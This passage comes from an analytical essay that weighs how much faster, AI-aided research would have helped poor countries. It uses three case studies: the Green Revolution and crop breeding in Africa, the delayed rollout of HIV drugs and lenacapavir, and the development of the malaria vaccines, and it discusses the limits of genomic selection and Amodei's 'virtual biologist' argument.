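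New varieties had raised food-crop yields in the average country by 44% by 2010, not counting any gains from shifting land and labour to the improved crops. Around 1975, incomes began to grow faster in countries that mostly grew wheat, rice and maize than in other countries. Workers left farming for more productive jobs. Fewer infants died, but birth rates fell enough to slow population growth, so each worker had fewer people to support.

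### What a ten-year delay would have cost

Gollin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate what developing countries would have looked like in 2010 if the new varieties had come later or not at all.

| In 2010 | Actual | Ten years later | 25 years later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $7,580 | $6,306 | $4,885 | $3,693 |
| Income per head, least developed countries | $2,051 | $1,659 | $1,223 | $922 |
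| Population (millions) | 5,296 | 5,519 | 5,850 | 6,231 |

A ten-year delay in high-yield crops would have made income per head 17% lower in 2010, and 19% lower in the least developed countries. The total loss since 1965 would have been $83 trillion, about one year of world output. This estimate strongly supports the argument that slowing research harms the poor.

The income estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a loss of anywhere from roughly 7% to 26%. The crops a country grows are also correlated with its region, and many of the rice growers are in East and South-East Asia, where export industries grew rapidly after 1965 partly for reasons unrelated to the new crops. Gollin and colleagues show that incomes in wheat, rice and maize countries had not been growing significantly faster before 1965, but that can't rule out an advantage that began later. They also leave out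 environmental damage and effects on world prices.

The ten years are also an assumption about how long others would have taken to do the work of the international centres. Evenson and Gollin (2001), in *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century*, estimated that national programmes alone would have achieved about 60% of the gains. They modelled world food markets, which bear more directly on poverty than GDP does. They calculated that without any Green Revolution, food prices in developing countries would have been 35 to 66% higher in 1999, and the share of young children who were malnourished would have been six to eight percentage points higher.

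CGIAR commissioned that study, and Gollin sat on one of its panels while writing early drafts of the 2021 paper. Still, CGIAR's entire 1998 budget was $349 million, so the research would have been a bargain even if the benefits were a small fraction of these estimates.

Evenson and Gollin's *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000* (2003) found that consumers generally gained from cheaper food, but farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than the prices they received. Farmers with no suitable new variety, many of them African, could face lower prices without lower costs.

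### Why Africa gained later and less

In the 1970s and 1980s, crop breeding added roughly 1% a year to the productivity of Asian farming and a quarter as much in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Evenson and Gollin. Africa gained less partly because many Africans live on cassava, sorghum, millet and yams, which scientists in rich countries had mostly ignored, so breeders had to start almost from nothing.

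Research programmes in Africa also lost time in the 1960s and 1970s because they tried to save it by releasing Asian and Latin American varieties instead of breeding from local plants. Apart from wheat, farmers planted little of what the programmes released. A plant that thrives in one place may fail in another with different pests, soils and rain. The United States had earlier had the same problem with hybrid maize, which took about 20 years longer to reach Alabama than Iowa because nobody had bred it for Alabama.

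Local adaptation mattered even where the Green Revolution succeeded. Evenson and Gollin report that India's first short-stemmed rices would have suited only about 35% of the rice land studied. Later generations, which also resisted diseases and pests, raised that share to over 80%. By 1998, breeders in more than 100 countries had released about 8,000 modern varieties of 11 crops, each of which took at least ten years to develop.

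Africa needs more of this work than most places but has paid for less of it. Soil can vary within a single village, so the right seed and fertilizer vary too. African countries have spent about $50 or less per farmer on agricultural research in most years since 1990, while Brazil spent about $1,200 in 2000. Around that time, Kenya had 25 agricultural research stations and Ghana had 14, compared with about 600 in the United States. The Green Revolution contributed to the shortfall, because it helped lower food prices, and donors lost interest in crop research as prices fell.

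To benefit from better seed, farmers also need things like fertilizer, irrigation and good roads. In some African countries, fertilizer costs more than twice as much as in the United States. Only about 0.5% of the continent's land is equipped for irrigation, and bad roads raise the price of everything farmers buy and reduce what they earn from their harvests. Randomized trials have tested credit, insurance and training separately, and each has usually raised the use of new technology only modestly. Comin and Mestieri could not explain why poor countries use technologies so little once they arrive. In African farming, the reason seems to be that farmers face different combinations of obstacles, so removing any one obstacle helps only some of them.

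Better maize varieties have not raised national yields in many African countries, according to *More bang for your buck* (2025), a study of African maize breeding. Ethiopia is the exception, and its government had also expanded fertilizer supply and farm advice. Studies of individual farms do find higher production and less severe poverty among those who adopted improved maize, so the seeds work. Between 2016 and 2021, farmers in eight countries of eastern and southern Africa more than tripled the area under new stress-tolerant hybrids, to almost 5 million hectares, but the average African maize field still yields about a fifth of its potential.

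Farmers do get around these obstacles when a crop pays well enough, as cocoa did in Ghana and cut flowers in Kenya. A good enough invention might therefore spread even where some of them remain, and the hope for AI in farming rests partly on this possibility.

### What AI could speed up

Once someone paid for the work, breeding IR8 took only four years from the first cross. The longer delay came earlier, when short plants already existed but hardly anyone was breeding food crops for the tropics on a large scale. Around 1960, India's national programme made at most a few dozen rice crosses a year, while the new institute in the Philippines soon averaged more than 2,500. A very capable AI system might have proposed the right cross sooner, but somebody would still have had to fund the institute.

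Narrow tools can help most with adapting crops to local conditions. The main one is genomic selection, which geneticists proposed in 2001. Breeders measure a set of plants in the field, read their DNA, and use a statistical model to find which genetic markers go with a trait such as resistance to a virus. They can then choose parents by their DNA instead of waiting several years for field results. Wheat breeders now use this method in Toluca, where Borlaug grew his summer crops, according to Seed Today's *Accelerating wheat breeding from Toluca in Mexico to the world*.

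A standard formula shows why the method can pay off even when its predictions are mediocre:

gain per year = (selection intensity × accuracy × genetic variation) ÷ years per breeding cycle

Selection intensity is how strictly breeders choose parents, and accuracy is the correlation between a plant's predicted and true value, with 1 being perfect. Suppose field trials have an accuracy of 0.8 and each breeding cycle takes five years, while DNA predictions have an accuracy of 0.6 and each cycle takes two. Other things being equal, breeding with DNA predictions makes progress almost twice as fast.

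*Using AI to Fight World Hunger* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, September 2026), a feature for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that AI tools greatly shorten the decade or more it takes to develop a new variety. The results so far are more modest. Cassava breeders routinely use genomic selection for disease resistance and other traits, with accuracies of 0.52 to 0.68, according to *Advances and prospects of genomic-assisted breeding in roots, tubers, and banana crops* (2026). But yam and banana breeders have not yet released a variety chosen by this method alone. For rice, simulations predict large gains, but *Accelerated breeding modernization* (2025) describes the field evidence as limited.

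*Genetic progress in rice yield* (2026) puts past gains from rice breeding in sub-Saharan Africa at 0.14 to 0.34% a year, against the 1.5% needed to keep up with demand. Even if breeding were twice as fast, the gains would be less than half of what is needed.

Genomic selection also needs field measurements, and collecting them takes up much of the decade it takes to breed a new variety. Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *Bruno* describes a cheap pushcart that carries smartphones past the plants and is already helping breeding programmes across Africa to collect data. Most of the more ambitious tools are still plans. Jawoo Koo's *Why crop breeding is entering an era of collaboration with AI* (2026) says that breeders in the CGIAR network "will soon" be able to use models that read crop traits from photographs. Koo, a CGIAR researcher, admits that some earlier digital tools cost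 too much or did not suit local conditions. In March, CGIAR (2026) announced a project with Google to build such a model, and its first task was to get the research centres to record data in the same way. Seed World's *Can AI Help Plant Breeders Outrun Climate Change?* covers the launch of GAIN-RT, a project that aims to predict which potatoes will withstand a harsher climate but has no results yet.

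General models are also useful as tools in this work. According to Koo, CGIAR has begun using language models to understand what farmers need, and breeders can use them to search recorded conversations in local languages for the reasons farmers reject new varieties. A more autonomous research system could also choose crosses, analyze results and plan trials for crops and districts that have never had a breeder of their own. Because Africa has so few agricultural scientists, this possibility is the best argument for generality in crop research.

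Even with a general AI system, breeders would still need to test new varieties in the field. *Why early-stage on-farm sparse testing could be a game changer* (Zaman-Allah, Werner and Cairns, 2024) points out that the poor soils and low inputs of small farms are hard to reproduce at research stations. Breeders therefore have to test on the farms themselves. Software can help them test fewer plants in better-chosen places, but they still have to wait for the next rainy season.

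Better advice also doesn't give farmers the means to follow it. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, imagines a Kenyan farmer who photographs her maize and learns from an AI app, in Kikuyu, that it has fall armyworm, a destructive caterpillar. But he writes, "Knowing the problem doesn't pay for the solution." In a trial in Tanzania, farmers received fertilizer recommendations for their own plots and vouchers that made the fertilizer cheaper. Their yields rose by over 150% compared with a control group, but many might not have been able to follow the advice without the vouchers.

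AI could help more by inventing crops that need fewer complements, such as fertilizer. Beans get nitrogen from the air with the help of bacteria in their roots, and scientists have tried for decades to give cereals the same ability. Maize that could do this would save African farmers much of the cost of fertilizer. Developing it is a hard, open-ended research problem of the kind Amodei has in mind for his virtual biologist. Breeders would still have to put the trait into local varieties and test them.

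## HIV drugs: an effective treatment that reached poor patients years late

The Green Revolution had to wait for breeders to produce new seeds, but doctors in rich countries had an effective treatment for HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, years before most of the people dying of the disease could get it. In 1996, researchers reported that three antiretroviral drugs taken together could turn a fatal infection into a chronic one. These drugs stop the virus from copying itself. The virus soon becomes resistant to any one drug taken alone, but rarely to three taken together. The drugs don't cure the infection, so patients have to take them for life.

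At first the treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year. In 2000, only one in a thousand people with HIV in Africa was getting it ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, *Driving a decade of change*, 2011). In February 2001, Cipla, an Indian maker of generic drugs (cheap copies of branded ones), offered the three-drug combination for $350 a year to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) and for $600 a year to governments. The same combination cost about $10,400 a year in the United States (MSF, *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day*, 2001).

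Donor money followed in 2002, when the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pools contributions, began work, and in 2003, when the United States launched its own programme, PEPFAR. In December 2003, the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV and AIDS, set a target of treating three million people by 2005. They missed it, but large-scale treatment had begun in Africa, about seven years after treatment became standard in rich countries. Worldwide, 7.6 million people were on treatment in 2010 and 32.1 million in 2025, according to UNAIDS (2026). That is more than three-quarters of the 41 million people with the virus.

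### What held treatment back

The drugs cost little to make but were expensive because patents gave their owners the sole right to sell them. Indian law at the time did not recognize patents on medicines, so several Indian firms could copy the drugs and compete on price. They could also combine all three drugs in one pill, even though three different companies held the patents in rich countries. Patients in rich countries did not get a three-in-one pill combining different companies' drugs until 2006.

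Other countries needed the legal right to buy the copies. In 1998, about 40 drug companies sued South Africa's government over a law meant to make cheap medicines easier to obtain. They dropped the case in April 2001 after a worldwide outcry. That November, World Trade Organization members meeting in Doha declared that governments could interpret patent rules to protect public health. More than 60 poor and middle-income countries have since bought generic versions of patented medicines on a large scale. By 2011, a year's supply of the most common HIV drug combination cost less than $60 (Ford, Calmy and Mills, 2011, *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa*).

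Even at that price, many governments could not pay for millions of patients. Donors had been reluctant to help. United Nations agencies, academics and aid officials had argued that preventing infections saved more lives per dollar than treating them. That was reasonable when treatment cost $10,000 a year, but cheap generics undermined the argument, and activists, many of them living with HIV, pressed governments to act. PEPFAR at first bought mostly branded drugs, but between 2005 and 2008 the generic share of its purchases rose from 15% to 89%, saving it an estimated $323 million.

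Sceptics had also said that the treatment was too complicated for African health systems. In rich countries, specialists prescribed the drugs and monitored patients with laboratory tests, but Malawi had a hundredth as many doctors per person as the United States, and more than half of Mozambique's doctors worked in the capital. Health ministries and charities simplified the work so that nurses could do most of the prescribing and follow-up, using standard guidelines and the three-in-one pill. WHO advised that tests of the immune system and of the amount of virus in the blood were desirable but should not be a condition for starting treatment. Ford and colleagues report that patients did as well as those in Western countries, and randomized trials later confirmed that nurses could manage the treatment safely.

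South Africa's own government was another obstacle. In 1999, President Thabo Mbeki called AZT, the oldest of the drugs, toxic, and he later questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. His health minister recommended garlic, beetroot and lemon juice for HIV. The government restricted the use of nevirapine, which greatly reduces the risk of a mother infecting her baby, even though the manufacturer had offered it free. It also obstructed a $72 million Global Fund grant to the province of KwaZulu-Natal.

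By 2005, South Africa was treating 23% of the people who needed the drugs. Botswana, with a similar epidemic and similar resources per person, was treating 85%, and Namibia 71%. The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African patients' movement, won a court order in 2002 that forced the government to provide nevirapine. The government began a public treatment programme in 2004, and official resistance ended after Mbeki left office in 2008. The programme has since become the largest in the world.

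### How many people died waiting

The best-known estimate of the deaths covers only South Africa and only the years 2000 to 2005. Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, used a simple formula for each year:

lives lost = AIDS deaths × (share of patients the government could have treated − share it did treat)

They assumed that treatment could have reached 5% of those in need in 2000 and 50% by 2005, as prices fell and donor money arrived.

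| Year | AIDS deaths | Treated | Could have been treated | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |

The total is 334,300 lives lost. On the cautious assumption that treatment would have given each of these patients an average of 6.7 more years, they lost 2.2 million years of life. The government's restrictions on nevirapine also led to about 35,000 babies being born with HIV.

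The estimate of lives lost depends heavily on how much treatment was feasible. It falls to 226,800 if coverage could have reached only 40% by 2005, and rises to 503,300 if South Africa could have matched Namibia's 70%. The economist Nicoli Nattrass instead estimated how many deaths would have been prevented if the whole country had provided the drugs at the same rate as the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy. She found 343,000 preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007, according to AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*.

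Both figures may be somewhat high. Johnson, May and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, fitted a model of the epidemic to South Africa's death records. They found that adult deaths from HIV peaked at 231,000 in 2006, whereas Chigwedere and colleagues had used 320,000 for 2005. Children account for some of that difference, but probably not all of it. Johnson and colleagues also estimated that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths between 2000 and 2014, and that it could have prevented 2.20 million if the country had followed WHO's treatment guidelines promptly from 2004. The difference of 480,000 deaths overlaps with the earlier estimates for 2004 and 2005, so adding them would count some people twice.

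Campaigners have claimed that up to 12 million people in Africa died needlessly before treatment became widely available. Common Dreams (2021) quotes the figure without explaining how it was calculated, and it is hard to believe. AIDS deaths in the 30 worst-hit countries, not all of them African, peaked at 2.1 million in 2005 (Granich, Gupta and colleagues, 2015, *Trends in AIDS Deaths, New Infections and ART Coverage*). Twelve million is almost six years of deaths at that rate, so the figure could be right only if nearly every African patient could have had the drugs almost as soon as they existed. The true number is still surely in the millions, because South Africa's government caused only part of the delay and the epidemic extended well beyond South Africa.

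### Would more capable AI have shortened the wait?

Better AI would have done little about the price of the drugs, because Cipla's chemists already knew how to make them. It would not have supplied the Global Fund's money either. Mbeki could consult any AIDS researcher in the world and rejected what nearly all of them told him, so he would probably have rejected the same advice from a computer. AI might have helped most with the shortage of staff, by guiding nurses through prescriptions and warning them of dangerous side effects, but health workers coped with that shortage by using simpler rules and a simpler pill.

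People who want fast AI progress have a better argument about the years before 1996. Scientists identified HIV in 1983 and needed 13 years to find a combination of drugs that worked. If they had needed only eight, and poor countries had then waited as long as they did, large-scale treatment in Africa would have begun around 1998 instead of 2003, well before deaths peaked. Faster research would then have saved many lives even if the politics had been equally bad. But the wait might have been longer, because donors acted only after the number of deaths had become a scandal.

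That argument doesn't necessarily mean a general system is needed. The 1996 treatment relied partly on a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. Chemists designed them to fit the known shape of a protein that the virus needs, and narrow tools are well suited to much of that work.

### Lenacapavir and the easier delivery of a better drug

Some inventions also make delivery easier, as the three-in-one pill did. A more recent example is lenacapavir, an injection that protects people from HIV for six months. The American company Gilead developed it over more than a decade. Earlier drugs could prevent infection too, but people had to take a pill every day, which many found difficult. A partner or parent who finds a young woman's pills can learn that she thinks she is at risk.

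The PURPOSE 1 trial, published by Linda-Gail Bekker and colleagues in 2024, randomly assigned more than 5,000 young women and girls in South Africa and Uganda to lenacapavir injections or one of two daily pills. None of the 2,134 who received lenacapavir caught HIV, compared with 16 of the 1,068 assigned to the older pill and 39 of the 2,136 assigned to the newer one. The researchers estimated that about 2.4% of such women would catch HIV in a year without any protection. Neither pill did significantly better than that, mainly because most of the women did not take it regularly. A second trial, PURPOSE 2, mostly enrolled men who have sex with men. Two of the 2,179 participants on lenacapavir caught HIV, compared with nine of the 1,086 on a daily pill.

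PURPOSE 1 is strong evidence that invention can solve a delivery problem. The pills work when people take them, and the women in all three groups could use the same well-staffed clinics. The injection succeeded because it was easier for them to keep up with. Ordinary clinics still have to test people for HIV, give the injection and bring them back six months later, but it is easier to organize two visits a year than to keep people taking a pill every day.

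Lenacapavir has also reached Africa much faster than the 1996 treatment did. Gilead licensed six manufacturers to make generic versions for 120 low- and middle-income countries in October 2024, before any regulator had approved the drug for prevention. American regulators approved it in June 2025, and the first doses arrived in Africa that November. By then, donors had agreed a generic price of $40 per person per year from 2027, while the list price in the United States was about $28,000. American regulators tentatively approved the first generic version 16 months after the original, according to Unitaid's *U.S. FDA approves first generic injectable lenacapavir for HIV prevention* (2026). Tentative approval means the drug meets American standards, so donors can buy it for other countries, although patents keep it off the American market.

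The first supplies of generic lenacapavir reached Zambia in November 2026, with a delivery to Uganda due within days and one to Zimbabwe in early 2027, according to The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). The gap between rich and poor countries had shrunk from about seven years to five months for the original drug and 17 months for the generic, mainly because the institutions built for the earlier treatment already existed. Indian manufacturers had experience with HIV drugs, regulators had a procedure for approving generics that only donors would buy, and the Global Fund could place large orders. Gilead also had good reason to avoid a repeat of the public anger of 2001. Its licence still excludes several middle-income countries, including Brazil, which hosted part of PURPOSE 2.

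By October 2026, 175,000 people in nine African countries had received lenacapavir, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026). If they all stayed on it and faced the same risk as the women in PURPOSE 1, the injection would prevent about 4,200 infections a year, compared with the 1.2 million people who caught HIV in 2025. So far the rollout resembles the pattern that Comin and Mestieri found for other recent technologies, which arrived early but were little used, though one year is too short to tell. Supply was the main limit that year. Demand far exceeded what Gilead provided, according to Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026).

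Generics should help with supply, but a smaller bottleneck remains. People starting lenacapavir also take tablets of the drug on the first two days, because the injection alone takes too long to build up protection. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) warns that a lack of these tablets could hold up the generic injection. The tablets already exist, so the problem is one of manufacturing and purchasing.

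Even at $40 a year, the cost of preventing an HIV infection depends on who gets the injection. Where 2.4% of people would otherwise catch HIV each year, preventing one infection takes about $1,700 worth of the drug. Where the risk is a tenth as high, it takes about $17,000 worth. Health workers therefore need to find the people at greatest risk, many of whom avoid clinics because they fear arrest or humiliation. Local community groups are often best at reaching these people, but were among the first to lose their funding in 2025.

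### The aid cuts of 2025

In January 2025 the United States froze its foreign aid, including PEPFAR. It soon exempted treatment, but not most prevention. International aid for HIV fell by 18% that year. Total HIV funding in low- and middle-income countries fell by about 6%, from $18.8 billion to $17.6 billion, because those countries provide much of it themselves.

The cuts did more visible damage to testing and prevention than to treatment. Between 2024 and 2025, HIV testing fell by 22% in the places with the most infections, and some condom programmes lost over 90% of their funding, according to Orlando Advocate's *‘Perilous moment’ threatens to reverse years of gains in HIV/AIDS response*. The number of people on treatment still rose by about a million. UNAIDS (2026) reported in July that new infections and deaths worldwide were at their lowest in more than 30 years, although infections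 had risen in 21 countries. Some of those increases may have had causes other than the cuts.

These figures don't show that the cuts were harmless. Someone who misses a test may not fall seriously ill for years, and people who stop treatment don't usually die at once. Counts of AIDS deaths also come partly from models. UNAIDS estimated 570,000 deaths in 2025, with a range of 430,000 to 780,000, which is wide enough to hide a considerable change.

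Forecasts of deaths from the cuts are much larger, but they describe hypothetical scenarios. In July 2025, UNAIDS estimated that if American-funded HIV services collapsed completely and nobody replaced them, about four million more people would die by 2029. The services did not collapse completely, so this figure does not estimate the effect of the actual cuts. In its November 2026 report, UNAIDS calculated that 1.3 million deaths could be avoided by 2030 if governments kept the promises in a new United Nations declaration on AIDS, but that figure does not measure deaths from the cuts either.

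A vaccine or a cure would make patients less dependent on donors, who now help pay for treatment every year. After four decades of research, neither is available for general use, and more capable AI might help find one. But a cure would have to be one that poor countries could afford and deliver. In 2023, American regulators approved two gene therapies for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that is most common in Africa. Each costs over $2 million per patient and requires chemotherapy in a specialized hospital.

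## Malaria vaccines and AI-aided drug discovery: how much of the wait is discovery

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them African children under five, according to allAfrica's *Gavi and Unicef Secure Lower Malaria Vaccine Price* (2026). Scientists began looking for a vaccine in the 1960s, and WHO recommended the first one, RTS,S, in 2021. Malaria is a fairer test than HIV of what faster discovery could do for the poor, because for decades nobody had a malaria vaccine to deliver, whereas most of the avoidable delay with HIV drugs came after they were invented.

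### How two vaccines came about

An infected mosquito injects parasites in a form called the sporozoite, which travels to the liver and multiplies. This is hard to stop because a single sporozoite that escapes the immune system can turn into 10,000 to 40,000 new parasites within a week, according to *Malaria vaccines* (El-Moamly and El-Sweify, 2023). The new parasites invade red blood cells and cause the fever. The parasite also has more than 5,000 genes and changes its surface proteins from one stage to the next, so researchers had little idea which proteins a vaccine should contain.

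In 1967 a team led by the immunologist Ruth Nussenzweig protected mice against malaria with sporozoites weakened by X-rays. The method was impractical for mass production because the sporozoites had to come from the salivary glands of mosquitoes. Around 1980 the team found a protein that covers the sporozoite, so a vaccine could contain a piece of that protein instead of whole parasites. The US Army and a forerunner of the drug company GSK began working on such a vaccine in 1984.

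RTS,S joins a piece of this protein to a protein from the hepatitis B virus. Yeast cells make the combined protein, which forms particles that resemble a virus and so provoke a stronger immune response. Early versions still worked badly. The team tried more than a dozen formulations before one with a new adjuvant, an ingredient that boosts the immune response, protected six of seven volunteers from malaria when infected mosquitoes bit them.

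A second vaccine, R21, is a simpler version of the first. Katharine Collins designed it as a doctoral student at Oxford. She told Dattani and Trefethen in *Inventing the second malaria vaccine* that she started from the RTS,S patent and looked for a way to leave out the surplus hepatitis protein.

The dates for RTS,S below come mainly from Works in Progress' *Why we didn’t get a malaria vaccine sooner* (2023) and from El-Moamly and El-Sweify.

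| Year | RTS,S | R21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Army and company scientists start work on the surface protein | |
| 1987 | They design RTS,S | |
| 1997 | A new formulation protects six of seven volunteers | |
| 1998 | First field trial, in about 300 Gambian men | |
| 1999–2001 | GSK and the Army team look for a partner to share the cost | |
| 2001–08 | Early trials in children | |
| 2009–14 | Phase 3 trial, 15,459 children in seven countries | Collins designs R21 (2010–14) |
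| 2015 | European regulator approves of the vaccine, WHO asks for pilots | |
| 2017 | | First published description |
| 2019 | Pilots begin in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi | |
| 2021 | WHO recommends wide use | Good results from a trial in 450 children |
| 2023 | | WHO recommends wide use |
| 2024 | Routine vaccination begins beyond the pilots | Routine vaccination begins |

### Where the years went

In the Gambian trial, RTS,S prevented 34% of infections over about four months. The Army then lost interest, because that was too little protection for soldiers. Because GSK expected hardly any profit, it would continue only if someone else shared the cost. The money came from the Gates Foundation, through a new malaria vaccine programme at PATH, a non-profit health organization.

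Researchers had to show that the vaccine was safe in adults, then older children, then younger children and finally infants, which alone took about ten years, according to Gavi's *It Took 35 years to Get a Malaria Vaccine. Why?* The team also had to turn empty concrete shells into laboratories at some trial sites. Ashley Birkett, who ran PATH's programme, described a cycle of producing data, raising money and designing the next trial.

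In the phase 3 trial, the vaccine cut malaria cases in young children by 36% over four years. But vaccinated children also had more meningitis, and more of the vaccinated girls died. WHO thought the vaccine probably hadn't caused either, but wanted to be sure and asked for large pilots in ordinary clinics. GSK stopped preparing its factory. Finding the money and staff and starting the pilots took four years, and establishing that the vaccine had caused neither problem took two more.

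The 40 years from 1984 to 2024 divide roughly as follows. The trial years for R21 include the waits between trials, because those waits are harder to date.

| Stage | RTS,S | R21 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 13 years (1984–97) | 4 years (2010–14) |
| Trials and pilots | 18 years (1997–99, 2001–15, 2019–21) | 9 years (2014–23) |
| Waiting for money or decisions | 6 years (1999–2001, 2015–19) | Included in trials |
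| Delivery, from WHO's recommendation to routine use | 3 years (2021–24) | 1 year (2023–24) |
| Total | 40 years | 14 years |

Discovery took about a third of the time for RTS,S. The six years of waiting are a minimum, because the trial years include many shorter pauses to raise money. According to Works in Progress, by 2015 RTS,S had spent 17 years in trials, compared with eight for the average vaccine, and the trials had cost over $550 million, compared with $100 million to $200 million for recent vaccines against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea.

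### Amodei's case for a virtual biologist

Amodei argues that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are new ways of measuring living things or intervening in them, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. He does not claim that AI would shorten every stage equally.

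He gives several reasons. The same few people often make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Successful projects have often been small and unfashionable, so ingenuity seems to have mattered more than money.

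Amodei therefore thinks progress depends on his virtual biologist and not on a tool that only analyzes data. Biologists often lack good data, and better analysis can't produce it, but a virtual biologist could by running experiments. It would also find treatments that work much better than today's, and those get through trials faster because, he says, much of the slowness of trials comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. For example, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in nine months.

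The history of malaria research supports much of this. Nussenzweig's group did the work on both the weakened sporozoites and the surface protein. It found the protein with monoclonal antibodies, then a new technique, and gene cloning made the protein possible to manufacture. Malaria research even has an equivalent of the CRISPR story. In 1948 two scientists in the Belgian Congo found a malaria parasite that infects rodents, but for 16 years laboratories elsewhere could not get mosquitoes to transmit it. Then two researchers went back to the original papers and noticed that the forest where the parasite lived was at 18 to 21°C, about ten degrees cooler than the laboratories. Once they lowered the temperature, the parasite completed its life cycle.

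An AI system that had read all the published research might have spotted that detail in an afternoon. A language model can find overlooked facts in old papers for a researcher who then decides what to test, so the example supports using general models as tools as much as it supports AGI.

The ten years from 1987 to 1997 fit the argument less well. No blood test reliably predicted who was protected, and malaria in mice differs from malaria in people, so the team had to try each promising formulation on volunteers. A virtual biologist might have chosen better candidates and tested more of them at once, but every round would still have needed volunteers, doses and months of follow-up. Amodei expects a century of progress to take five to ten years rather than one because he allows for this kind of delay.

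### What tenfold faster discovery would have saved

Suppose discovery had nevertheless gone ten times as fast and everything else had taken as long as it did. The time saved would depend on when we say discovery began and ended.

| What counts as discovery | Actual time | Ten times faster | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start of the project to the design of RTS,S (1984–87) | 3 years | 0.3 years | 2.7 years |
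| From the start of the project to a version that worked (1984–97) | 13 years | 1.3 years | 11.7 years |
| From the first protected mice to a version that worked (1967–97) | 30 years | 3 years | 27 years |
| R21 (2010–14) | 4 years | 0.4 years | 3.6 years |

The middle estimate for RTS,S is the most natural, because discovery isn't complete until the vaccine works. By that estimate, routine vaccination would have begun around 2012 instead of 2024. The 27-year estimate most favors Amodei's argument, because he has in mind general advances in method, not just one project.

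A research team estimated in 2020 that RTS,S could save 14,000 to 51,000 young children a year, depending on how countries used it. At that rate, the vaccine could have saved between 160,000 and 600,000 lives over the 11.7-year delay. This figure assumes that the vaccine would have reached full scale immediately, which it has not done. But malaria also killed more children in the 2000s than it does now, so the vaccine might have saved more of them each year.

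The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the later stages would also have started earlier. A working vaccine in 1985 would have been too weak for the Army, as the real one was in 1999, and PATH had no malaria programme to take it over. Gavi, the alliance that now pays for most vaccines in poor countries, did not exist until 2000. The vaccine might have gone unused for most of the time saved. But somebody might have been shamed into paying for a proven vaccine, as happened with the HIV drugs, so the true saving could be anywhere between almost nothing and 12 years.

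Ordinary funding and a normal approval process would have helped at least as much. A successful vaccine takes nine years on average to get through trials and win approval, but RTS,S took 23, from 1998 to 2021. Matching the average would have saved 14 years with no change in the science, although part of the delay arose because the parasite is hard to vaccinate against.

### Do better vaccines get through trials faster?

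Faster discovery might also have produced a better vaccine, and this is where Amodei's argument about large effects comes in. The statistics are on his side. To detect a difference reliably, a trial needs roughly this many children in each group:

children per group = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p is the share of unvaccinated children who fall ill during the trial, q is the share of vaccinated children who do, and 7.84 reflects the usual standards of proof. If 10% of unvaccinated children fall ill, a trial needs about 1,350 children per group to test a vaccine that prevents 30% of cases, and about 100 per group to test one that prevents 90%.

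However, a trial that small would provide very little evidence about safety. If none of 100 vaccinated children has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would be unacceptable in a vaccine for healthy children. The meningitis warning came from a much larger trial, which found 21 cases among some 5,900 vaccinated older children and one among about 3,000 others. This chance pattern would have appeared with a stronger vaccine too. WHO might have been more willing to accept the risk and monitor safety during the roll-out, because the benefit would have been much greater. But even a drug as effective as lenacapavir, the HIV injection, needed a trial with thousands of participants.

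Trials also need time to show how long protection lasts. RTS,S prevented 56% of cases in the first year, and most of the later disappointment came because its protection faded. No trial could have measured that in nine months. The speed of the Covid-19 vaccines also owed a lot to governments, which paid for large trials and factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Birkett considers malaria "probably an order of magnitude more difficult" as a target.

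The last step in Amodei's argument is the claim that medicines, once developed, generally reach people. The malaria vaccines partly confirm this. UNICEF has delivered more than 74 million doses since 2024, enough for about 18 million full courses, and 25 African countries now include the vaccines in routine immunization. According to ABC News' *The new malaria vaccine helps in Africa but faces dosing test* (2026), RTS,S cut deaths among eligible children in the pilot countries by 13%, a large effect for a modestly effective vaccine.

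But each child needs four doses of the vaccine, the last around the second birthday. In the pilots, about 80% of children got the first dose and 46% got the fourth. In Cameroon, only 25% got the fourth dose in 2025. Parents liked the vaccine but missed appointments because of transport costs, work or a lack of reminders. Because of cuts in foreign aid, Gavi guarantees enough vaccine for at most 70% of eligible children in the poorest countries. The delay was worse for malaria drugs. Chinese scientists discovered artemisinin, the basis of today's standard treatment, in a programme that began in the 1960s. According to the Center for Global Development, it took almost a decade to spread beyond China and another twenty years to become widely available where malaria was common.

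### What narrow tools have done so far

AlphaFold's predictions can spare researchers months or years of laboratory work to determine a protein's shape. Google DeepMind put them online for free in 2021 and soon added predictions for the proteins of 17 organisms linked to neglected tropical diseases. By the company's own count, more than three million researchers had used AlphaFold by late 2025, over a million of them in low- and middle-income countries.

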